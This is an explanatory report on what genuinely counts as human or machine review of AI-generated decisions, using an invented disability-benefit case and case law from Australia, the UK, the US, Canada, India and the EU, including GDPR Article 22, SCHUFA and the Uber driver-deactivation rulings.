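# Machine reports, machine reviews and human approval: what counts as reviewing an AI decision

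## What a report, a review and an approval are

Government agencies, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read the documents in a case and recommend a decision, such as whether to pay a benefit or grant a loan. A second AI system may check the first one's work, and a member of staff may have to click a button before the decision takes effect. Organisations often call the result a "reviewed" decision or say there was a "human in the loop". Either phrase can apply whether or not anyone went through the evidence and could have decided differently.

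In a report, a person or a machine states a conclusion about a case. In a review, a person or a machine examines the case afresh and could reach a different conclusion. In an approval, someone makes a decision take effect. Each can happen without the others. For example, an agency can file a report and never act on it, and an official can approve a decision without reading any of the evidence.

A machine-generated report is a document or score that gives an AI system's findings or recommendation on a case. Machine review is any examination of a report or decision by an automated process that can reject it, even if the process never examines the evidence. This is a looser definition than the one just given for review.

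### The benefit file

In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability benefit that an agency pays to people who cannot walk more than 50 metres without stopping. Her file contains an application form and a letter from her hospital consultant, who wrote that she could walk 400 metres before her operation in March and now manages about 40. Model A, the AI system that prepares cases for the agency, mistakes 400 metres for her current limit. It writes in its report that she can walk 400 metres according to the medical evidence, that the limit for the benefit is 50, and that the agency should refuse her application. The recommendation follows logically from the 400-metre figure, but it is wrong because she could walk that far only before her operation.

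Suppose the agency wants a check before it sends the refusal. The easiest option is to have Model A review its own report. A may well catch a slip of logic, and it may notice the second figure if it rereads the consultant's letter. But whatever led it to misread the sentence the first time is still present, and it now also has its own conclusion in front of it.

The agency could instead give only the report to a different system, Model B. B can check whether the recommendation follows from the findings, and it does. B cannot discover that the woman walks 40 metres, because that number is not in the report. A far more capable model could not discover it either.

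The agency could instead give B the original file first, let it work out an answer, and only then show it A's conclusion. If B reads the letter correctly, the two answers conflict and somebody has to find out why. But B might misread the same sentence, so it is an independent check only to the extent that its evidence, method and errors are separate enough from A's for it to catch A's mistakes.

The case then reaches a caseworker. Her screen shows a one-line summary, with a walking distance of 400 metres and a recommendation to refuse, above a button marked "approve". She clicks it, and the refusal becomes the agency's decision. Suppose a colleague instead opens the file, reads the consultant's letter, sees the figure of 40 and grants the benefit. He has reviewed the case because he examined the evidence, and he would still have reviewed it if Model A had read the letter correctly and he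 had clicked "approve". The first caseworker gave a ceremonial approval, a human sign-off without examining the merits, also called rubber-stamping. A caseworker who studied A's report carefully but didn't open the file would have worked harder and still missed the error, for the same reason that B did.

### Merits review and judicial review

Administrative law, which governs decisions by public authorities, has a developed account of what examining a case afresh involves. In Australia, the Administrative Review Tribunal does most of this work, which lawyers call merits review. The tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024 and hears challenges to decisions under more than 400 federal laws and instruments, including decisions on welfare payments and disability insurance.

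*What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) defines merit review as a process in which someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the facts, law and policy of a decision and determines the "correct and preferable" decision. This guidance came from the Administrative Review Council, which then advised the Australian government on such matters. A decision is correct if it is made according to law. The law often permits a range of decisions, and the preferable one is the best of these on the relevant facts. Courts and the current statute, the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, instead use "correct or preferable". The reasoning is that some questions have one right answer and others call for discretion.

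The leading case shows how much a fresh examination can differ from the original. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of *Nelson Guang Lai Shi v Migration Agents Registration Authority* (2008), the authority that registers migration agents cancelled Mr Shi's registration after finding that he had breached its code of conduct 98 times. The tribunal went through the evidence itself and found 51 breaches. It also considered how he had worked under another agent's supervision in the two years since the cancellation, and then replaced the cancellation with a caution and conditions. The authority objected that the tribunal should have asked only whether cancellation was right on the day the authority ordered it.

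The High Court of Australia rejected that argument. Its judges relied on a test from *Drake*, a 1979 deportation case, under which the tribunal decides whether the decision was the correct or preferable one on the material before the tribunal. That material may differ from what the original decision-maker had. The tribunal's task, in a phrase the court borrowed from older tax cases, is "to do over again" what the first decision-maker did. Justice Kiefel, also drawing on *Drake*, added that the tribunal makes an independent assessment and reviews the actual decision, not the reasons for it. By that standard, if Model B has only the report on the benefit file, it is examining A's reasons and cannot review the decision.

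The tribunal's procedure allows it to do this. Under the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, the agency has 28 days from notice of the application to hand over a statement of reasons and every other relevant document it holds. The applicant must have a reasonable chance to present evidence and make submissions, and the tribunal may use all the powers the original decision-maker had. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure* (2025), the tribunal must then affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it either substitutes a new one or sends the matter back with orders or recommendations. In the benefit case, a tribunal member would therefore receive the consultant's letter as well as A's account of it, and could pay the claimant without first proving that anyone at the agency had made an error.

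A reviewer can decide afresh even after seeing the original decision. The High Court accepted that a tribunal may treat that decision as part of its material, especially where the first decision-maker had special expertise, so long as the tribunal reaches its own conclusion. Seeing A's report does not by itself disqualify a reviewer. Keeping A's conclusion from Model B until B has formed its own is an extra precaution against B simply following A, and tribunals have conducted merits review without it.

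A court conducting judicial review asks whether the decision was lawful: whether the official had the power, followed a fair procedure and applied the right legal test. It does not ordinarily consider whether the official got the facts right or made the best choice. According to the Administrative Review Council, a court produces findings in law, while a merits reviewer produces a correct and preferable decision. The Shi litigation illustrates the limit on courts, although strictly it was an appeal on a question of law. The first judge to hear it thought the tribunal had asked itself the wrong question, so he sent the case back and did not decide for himself whether Mr Shi was fit to practise. If the woman in the benefit case went to court, a judge might well find that the agency had properly applied the 50-metre rule to a finding of 400 metres, and leave that finding in place.

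From here on, this report uses "merits review" more broadly than Australian lawyers do, to mean any fresh examination of the facts and reasons of a case by someone who can substitute a different decision. The caseworker who opened the file was doing merits review, even though he works for the agency and was making the first decision on the claim. An auditor who reads the same file but can only send a note to management is not doing merits review.

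### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Model A's report harms nobody until somebody acts on it. The Administrative Review Council used this feature, and the recipient's freedom to reject a recommendation, to distinguish recommendations from decisions. Its example was a committee that advised the health minister on which drugs to subsidise. Even if a tribunal replaced the committee's advice with better advice, the minister could ignore both. The Council therefore thought that merits review should normally wait for the decision itself, but it made an exception for any so-called recommendation that has operative effect in fact. It was thinking of statutory committees, but the exception fits the benefit agency rather well. If caseworkers approve whatever A writes, A in practice decides the claim when it finishes the report, even if the caseworkers have the formal authority.

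Reaching a conclusion and giving it effect are separate steps for tribunals as well. A decision of the Administrative Review Tribunal generally takes effect when the parties receive it, but the tribunal may name a later date. Until then, the original decision usually stands, so a claimant who challenges a refusal to pay goes without the money during the review unless the tribunal orders otherwise.

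In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia accepted on appeal that an outward act can occur with no decision behind it. A taxpayer had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt, but the tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he owed more (Huggins, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018). The majority held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. According to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer generated letters and the law* (2019), the reason was that no related mental decision lay behind the letter. The ruling drew criticism, and *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of the word "decision". The case establishes that a court may look behind an outward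 act and ask whether anyone reached a conclusion. It does not settle whether clicking "approve" on an unread refusal counts as a decision, since the caseworker at least intends the refusal to go out.

### Gates and switches

The phrase "human in the loop" is vague about what the human contributes. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal definition, on which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation. At one level of the scale, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, the human has a limited time to veto before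 the computer acts. The scale treats this as one more increment, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has.

The agency's "approve" button makes the caseworker a gate, because no refusal is sent until she clicks it. If the agency changed the system so that refusals went out after 48 hours unless she stopped them, she would become a switch. Both terms describe only her causal position, so they apply whether or not she looks at the case. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", and that a person who clicks "approve" for every case without genuine judgement does not become an overseer by doing so.

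A person can also review a decision without making a causal difference to it. A caseworker with only a veto might read every file during the 48 hours and let the sound refusals stand. Those cases would have ended the same way without her, but she has reviewed each of them, and she would have stopped the woman's refusal. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They reserve the word "overseer" for someone in the corrective role who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene. One person can hold both roles, but they warn that whoever keeps a process running may lose the distance needed to judge it.

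They also ask whether a person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. The caseworker could, because the consultant's letter is in the file. But she meets this test even if she never opens the letter. Until she does, everything she believes about how far the claimant can walk comes from Model A, so she provides no check on A on that point.

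### Four views of what review requires

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what counts as reviewing a machine's recommendation. Some think approval by an authorised person is enough, because that person takes responsibility for the decision and may choose how to satisfy themselves that it is right. Others think a person must examine the merits, a requirement related to the test of "meaningful human involvement" in UK and EU data protection law. A third group thinks a separate machine can do the review, provided it can catch the first machine's mistakes and stop the decision. A fourth group thinks case-by-case checking is the wrong safeguard, and that an agency protects claimants better by testing and monitoring the whole system for the kind of error Model A made.

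## The view that approval by an authorised person is enough

On the first of these views, the caseworker who clicked "approve" without reading the refusal did all that the law should require. The agency had authorised her to refuse claims, and she refused one. It was up to her whether to trust the system that wrote the summary, and she and the agency are accountable if she was wrong to.

Governments could hardly work without something like this view, though it sounds lax when the example is a wrongly refused disability benefit. Legislation gives powers to whoever holds an office, and a minister may hold far more of them than one person could exercise. English law dealt with this problem in *Carltona*, a wartime case in which a senior civil servant requisitioned a food factory using a power that a regulation gave to the Commissioners of Works. The owners objected that the Commissioners themselves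 had never considered the matter, but the Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers cannot personally do everything the law assigns to them, so officials normally act under their authority, and an official's decision is legally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for choosing an official too junior to make it.

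Under *Carltona*, a decision by an authorised civil servant counts as the minister's decision. A civil servant had dealt with the requisition in that case, so the court did not have to decide what would follow if nobody in the ministry had done so.

### The stockyard cases

American courts came closer to that question in a long dispute over stockyard fees. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture ordered new maximum fees for the agencies that bought and sold animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his own staff. An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the order.

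In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agencies challenging an order by the Secretary of Agriculture were entitled to try to prove that he had not considered the evidence and, if they succeeded, to have the order set aside. The statute required a "full hearing", and whoever made the findings had to consider the evidence: "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the testimony and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary himself had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified his findings. The order recited "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat those words as conclusive, since an official could otherwise defeat the statute's conditions "by mere assertion". Clicking "approve" on an AI decision is much the same kind of assertion, so it does not by itself prove that the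 approver considered the evidence.

However, the judges later accepted a modest effort as consideration. The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, which ran to about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits, to get its drift. He had also taken home and read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. After several meetings with officials, he accepted the 180 findings that his staff had drafted, apart from some changes to the rates. He called the order his "own independent reactions" to those findings. In its second *Morgan v. United States* ruling, in 1938, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough. It held that a court should not probe an official's mental processes if he gave the hearing that the law required. But it struck the order down because the agencies had never had a chance to see the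 staff's proposed findings and answer them.

The Secretary then set rates for the disputed years again, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at trial about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this questioning. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He argued that questioning a judge in that way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts owed the administrative process the same respect.

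A defender of approval can argue from the 1941 ruling that if no court may ask what the caseworker was thinking, the law can check only that an authorised person acted and that the record looks regular. A duty to think hard about each case would then be unenforceable. But a limit on what courts may ask does not change what officials must do, and the 1941 ruling left the duty to hear in place and even cited the 1936 opinion with approval. That duty came from a statute that required a full hearing, and the 1936 opinion expressly distinguished such proceedings from ordinary executive action, so the *Morgan* cases do not establish that every official who signs something must first weigh the evidence.

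### The presumption of regularity

Courts rarely examine what an official was thinking, so they need a default assumption about it. American courts presume that public officials "have properly discharged their official duties", as Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* puts it. A challenger who wants evidence from outside the official record must normally make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) defends the presumption on the practical grounds that it stops small procedural errors from paralysing the executive and lets decision-makers rely on their staff to manage very large records.

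Evidence can rebut the presumption, and American judges have recently become much more willing to find that it has. By March 2026, Just Security had identified 90 cases since the start of the second Trump administration in which courts expressed distrust of the federal government's factual claims. The Supreme Court moved the same way in *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the removal of a Federal Reserve governor. According to Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"*, the majority repeated an earlier warning that judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens.

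Those disputes mostly concern officials who gave false reasons, which is a different fault from leaving a file unread, but the presumption can be challenged in the same way in both situations. Presuming that an official read the file is reasonable when officials generally do, but it would be much less reasonable if an agency's own logs showed caseworkers approving refusals within seconds. Evidence of this kind counted against a debt-collection lawyer in the American case of *Bock v. Pressler*.

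### Software behind the signature

In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Brown of the Federal Court of Canada applied this reasoning to software. A visa officer had refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen who wanted to start a business installing lifts and escalators. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was produced by artificial intelligence, namely Chinook, a program that immigration officers use to process applications. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled material for the decision but held that its use was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to ask whether it was fair and reasonable. He wrote that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". He also relied on the rule that courts deem an officer to have considered all the evidence.

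This is very nearly the full approval view, but the facts make it a weaker precedent than it looks. The immigration department (IRCC) built Chinook, and its *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays case information and uses no AI. The officer also objected in the notes that this business plan projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of a single client, and that it budgeted for an office but no warehouse. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the officer had simply adopted a machine's conclusion.

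Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe later Canadian rulings that kept the principle and examined the reasons more closely. An applicant named Raja lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were largely stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. The judge did not object to stock phrases as such, but he had to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts, and he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the court overturned a refusal that did not respond to the applicant's detailed account of her study plans. The court also overturned the refusal in *Mehrara* (2024), although it did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

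These judges used written reasons as indirect evidence that an official had thought about the case. That works reasonably well when inattentive officials produce boilerplate, but badly with Model A, whose report on the benefit claim gives a specific figure, attributes it to the medical evidence and applies the right rule. A caseworker could adopt those reasons without reading them and leave a record that suggests more careful thought than many records written by caseworkers who did consider the case.

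The Australian tax case *Pintarich* appears to contradict this view, since an authorised official's outward act was not enough. The officer had typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and posted a letter that he never read. Its terms let a taxpayer who owed almost $1.16 million settle the debt for about $839,000. The majority of the Federal Court of Australia applied a two-part test: someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process, and an overt act must then make that conclusion final. The officer had not reached a conclusion, because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much interest and had meant to leave the question for later. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success.

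Justice Kerr's dissent gives the approval view more support. He thought that when an authorised officer acts on a matter before him, and the result looks to outsiders like a decision, it is one. In his view, the officer's failure to check the letter made no difference, just as it would have made none if he had dictated the letter and signed a typist's faulty copy unread. He wrote that the expectation that a human mind stands behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and he pointed to an Australian statute that already provides for computer programs to make decisions. But Kerr wanted to hold the tax office to what it had sent. In his account, the officer had evaluated the taxpayer's case by speaking to him and his accountant, but had not checked the text of the letter. A court can treat an unread letter as binding without treating it as reviewed, and supporters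 of the approval view tend to equate the two.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

Courts have since overturned decisions containing text that generative AI wrote, even though officials had signed them. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed a tax assessment that relied on court rulings an AI tool had invented, according to Mint's *HC quashes I-T order citing use of flawed AI-generated case law* (2025). The Supreme Court of India's *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India* (2026) concerned a customs officer who had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a man accused of passing off natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones. The judges found that some of the authorities cited in the order did not exist and others did not support the officer's points. They set the penalty aside without considering whether the man was guilty, and sent the case to a different officer of the same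 rank. They relied on an earlier ruling that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", however slight the influence of the invented material.

A Quebec court reached a similar result for a reason that bears more directly on approval. It quashed an arbitrator's award because AI had generated significant portions of it, including the only articles and rulings on which the legal analysis relied. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* explains that the court accepted that clerks and colleagues may help an arbitrator draft reasons, provided that the person appointed actually decides. This arbitrator had in effect handed the decision to someone, or something, that the parties had not appointed. The court also indicated that signs of AI use may justify asking a decision-maker how they used it, including what prompts they typed. The 1941 *Morgan*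 ruling forbade that sort of questioning. The Quebec case was a private arbitration, so courts may or may not extend its reasoning to public officials.

In May 2026, an American court applied comparable reasoning to a government body. The chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities had signed notices ending many grants. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, had chosen the grants with the help of ChatGPT, then drafted and sent the notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Judge McMahon found that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over the terminations without statutory power, as SDNY Blog reports. The chair's signature did not make the decision the chair's own, because other people had already made it. The judge also found that the terminations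 violated the First Amendment, so the ruling does not rest only on who made the decision.

In nearly all of these cases the official left visible evidence. The Indian and Quebec decisions cited sources that anyone searching for them would fail to find. In another Indian case, reported by ThePrint, a tax officer had not deleted the AI tool's offer to "make it lethal" from the text, and the High Court told the department to examine the facts independently before issuing any fresh order. Model A's error leaves no such evidence. The consultant's letter exists and contains the figure of 400 metres, so a court would have to read the letter to discover the error.

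### When nobody weighed the case

Officials have always signed other people's work, but those people had usually considered the case. In the stockyard dispute, an examiner heard the witnesses and the department's staff analysed the testimony. The Secretary adopted judgements that people had made and could defend to him in a meeting. He had also read the agencies' own briefs, which gave him an account of the case that his staff had not written. By contrast, nobody at the caseworker's agency has weighed the woman's claim before it reaches the screen, so if the caseworker does not weigh it, no person has. The screen also shows only Model A's account of the claim.

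I think the best reply available to a defender of this view is that reliability makes a subordinate's work safe to sign, and that being human matters little. If Model A misreads fewer medical letters than the clerks it replaced, it would be strange to let officials rely on the clerks but not on Model A. But this reply abandons the view that approval is enough. Evidence of how often Model A errs would justify relying on it, but somebody has to collect that evidence, and the caseworker's authority to approve the decision adds nothing to it.

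### Answerability

The remaining argument is that a named signatory can be held responsible. A person who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it, and the claimant knows whose decision to challenge. The Supreme Court of India left it to the customs officer's employer to decide what action to take against him, which it could not have done with a language model. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* reports that when English prosecutors cited fictitious authorities in an extradition appeal, the Crown Prosecution Service accepted that generative AI was the likely source but attributed the error to the lawyer who had failed to check them.

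However, a person can be answerable for a check without having made it. The customs officer was answerable throughout, and he still signed an order full of invented law. Critics add that signatories can take the blame for systems they do not control. English law also expects decision-makers to make reasonable inquiries before deciding (the *Tameside* duty), and accepting blame afterwards does not satisfy that duty.

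An organisation often remains liable for a decision whether a clerk, a model or nobody considered the claim, and this matters to the person harmed. A defender of the view can therefore rely on the organisation's liability instead of the individual's. But if the organisation is liable whether or not a caseworker clicks "approve", its liability cannot be what makes the click a review.

Liability also does not always extend as far as the argument assumes. The taxpayer in *Pintarich* paid the sum in the letter by the deadline, using money that his bank had lent him after seeing the letter, and the tax office could still pursue him for nearly all the interest. The Federal Court of Australia acknowledged that this might seem unfair. But it refused to let him argue for the first time on appeal that the letter bound the office by contract or estoppel (a rule that can stop someone going back on a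 statement another person has relied on), so those arguments remained untested. The woman who was refused a disability benefit is better placed if she can appeal to a tribunal that will read her consultant's letter, but she first has to suspect that the agency misread it.

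## The view that a person must examine the merits

On the second view, the caseworker's click shows who took responsibility for the refusal, but nobody has reviewed the claim. Before the agency refuses the claim, someone with the power to grant it must open the file, read the consultant's letter and reach their own conclusion.

The obvious argument for this view is accuracy, since a person who read the letter would probably notice that the woman now walks only 40 metres. But if a later version of Model A misread fewer letters than the agency's staff, anyone who cared only about accuracy would want the staff to stop interfering. Supporters therefore also give reasons that would still apply in that case.

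### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human review on the ground that individual justice needs human judgement. By individual justice he means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from previous ones. A system that learns from past data cannot do this, because it reaches every conclusion by generalising from past cases. Binns accepts that such a system may serve other kinds of justice, such as consistency.

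A-level grades in 2020 show what can go wrong when no person examines the merits. These exams decide most university places in England, and when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting them, exam boards used an algorithm to produce grades. The judge Lord Sales writes in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that the data included past results at the pupil's school and teachers' rankings of their pupils. The law firm Pinsent Masons objects that other students' past performance cannot be relevant to the grade a student's own performance merits. A gifted pupil at a school with poor results could get a lower grade because earlier pupils had done badly.

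Individual justice is a weaker reason for a person to examine a claim when the law leaves nothing to judge. If a claimant can always walk 80 metres without stopping and the limit is 50, a caseworker who reads the whole file must still refuse. But if another claimant manages 70 metres on most days and 20 when her pain flares up, somebody has to decide what "cannot walk more than 50 metres" means in her case, because the people who wrote the rule may never have considered it. The woman in the original example needs no such judgement, because she plainly qualifies once somebody reads the letter correctly.

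### Reasons, and someone to persuade

Supporters also argue that an agency owes reasons to the people it refuses. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* notes that the law may entitle someone to enough information to understand how an authority reached its decision, and that opaque use of AI makes this hard to provide. Model A's report gives clear, specific reasons, but supporters object that nobody at the agency holds them. If the woman rang the caseworker and asked why the agency thought she could walk 400 metres, the caseworker could only read her the report from the screen.

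Someone who objects to a decision also wants a chance to change the decider's mind. English law protects this chance through the rule that officials must not fetter their discretion, meaning they must not commit in advance to one answer. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1970, the House of Lords allowed a public authority to follow a general policy as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Pinsent Masons applies the rule to algorithms, arguing that when an official may choose among several outcomes, a process that only lets them accept or reject a machine's recommendation unlawfully fetters their discretion. The benefit agency's screen is more restrictive, because it has only an "approve" button even though the law might allow the caseworker to request a fresh medical report or make a temporary award.

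Openness to argument no longer clearly separates people from machines, however, because a language model can read a claimant's objections and change its recommendation. Supporters can reply that the claimant wants to persuade someone who has the power to decide and will have to defend the result. Some would add that it is disrespectful to leave a serious decision about a person to a machine, even if the machine gets it right. Error rates cannot refute that moral claim. But the agency still cannot learn from it what the person has to do, and a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) observed that it remains unclear how human intervention makes a decision legitimate. The person's presence might imply accountability or be largely symbolic.

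### Aziz Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a human decide. He considers justifications based on accuracy across the population, people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not reasoned well enough or tailored enough to the individual, and harm to others. He finds that none of them supports such a right. He would usually favor a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

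The objection is strong because the realistic alternative to a machine is a busy official. A caseworker with a long queue also generalises from earlier claimants. She may write her reasons after she has made up her mind, and may be impossible to persuade. The human visa officers in Canada who refused people in stock phrases gave them little individual justice.

This defeats a right to just any human decision. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that someone must examine the merits, because a caseworker who copies out stock phrases without considering the file also fails that standard. Aziz Huq's substitute would give the woman a right to a well-calibrated system. In such a system, about 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent chance of qualifying do qualify. Calibration is measured across many cases, so Model A could be well calibrated and still misread this letter. The right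 would not by itself give her anyone to show the letter to.

He could answer that a person who reads every file will misread some, and that the agency might make more correct decisions by spending the same money on testing Model A. That depends on how often human reviewers catch errors, which supporters of individual justice cannot establish by argument.

### Article 22 and fabricated involvement

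The best-known legal form of the view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

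European regulators wrote in guidelines they revised in February 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and the Dutch privacy regulator repeated the warning in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). In their view, a decision can still be "solely" automated if the organisation employs someone just to click "approve". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data. The caseworker who approved the refusal unread had the authority and perhaps the competence, but she considered almost none of the data, so on the regulators' reading the agency's decision was solely automated.

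Article 22 protects people only from solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for applying the same limit to a related right, the right to information about the logic of an automated decision. Even when a person formally takes a decision, an algorithm can play a crucial part in it, and the people affected still have an interest in an explanation. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 upheld a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

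In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new wording would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not change the distinction between a solely automated decision and one with real human involvement. Meanwhile, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, published in December 2026, European regulators have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2027.

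### When a score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

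The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the person could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender usually could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

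The ruling resembles the Australian Administrative Review Council's exception for a recommendation that has operative effect in fact. Both apply to the step that settles the outcome, whatever its official label. If the benefit agency bought Model A's reports from a contractor and caseworkers nearly always followed them, the contractor could be taking automated decisions under *SCHUFA*. The court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score, so it is unclear how far a caseworker would have to depart from Model A's recommendations before those recommendations stopped counting as decisions. The rate of agreement is not enough to tell, because a caseworker who read every file would also agree with a very accurate model nearly every time.

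### Uber's fraud team

Uber, the ride-hailing company, failed to convince a later court that its staff had been involved in some decisions, and a regulator found that no staff were involved in others. The court case began when four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the first court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

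In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for three of the four drivers. Uber described much the same procedure, with two members of its risk team taking the final step, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But Uber did not explain how those people had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. The court also could not point to examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

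The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview gives the driver someone to persuade and leaves evidence that a person took part. It does not prove that the interviewer weighed the case, since a manager can listen and then do what the software recommended.

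Unlike the courts that presume officials have done their duty, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also would not assume that Uber's staff had followed the company's protocols. Uber had to show what they did. That rule is much better for the person affected, who cannot find out how long an employee in Kraków spent on the file. Uber was slow to comply with the court's order to disclose information, and in October 2023 a judge held that it owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023).

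In a far larger case, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's systems suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed them first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

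Uber has appealed and disputes the facts. It told reporters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026). It also said that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings.

If the regulator is right, the fine concerns an easy case in which nobody was there to review anything, so it is little guide to how much a reviewer must do. The Court of Appeal's ruling is a better guide to the caseworker's position, although it concerned only four drivers and depended partly on what Uber failed to prove. A company that responded to the fine by hiring people to click "approve" could still break the law, because its situation would then resemble the one the court ruled on.

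### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

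The new rules are more permissive. An organisation may now take most significant decisions by machine if, as Article 22C requires, it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

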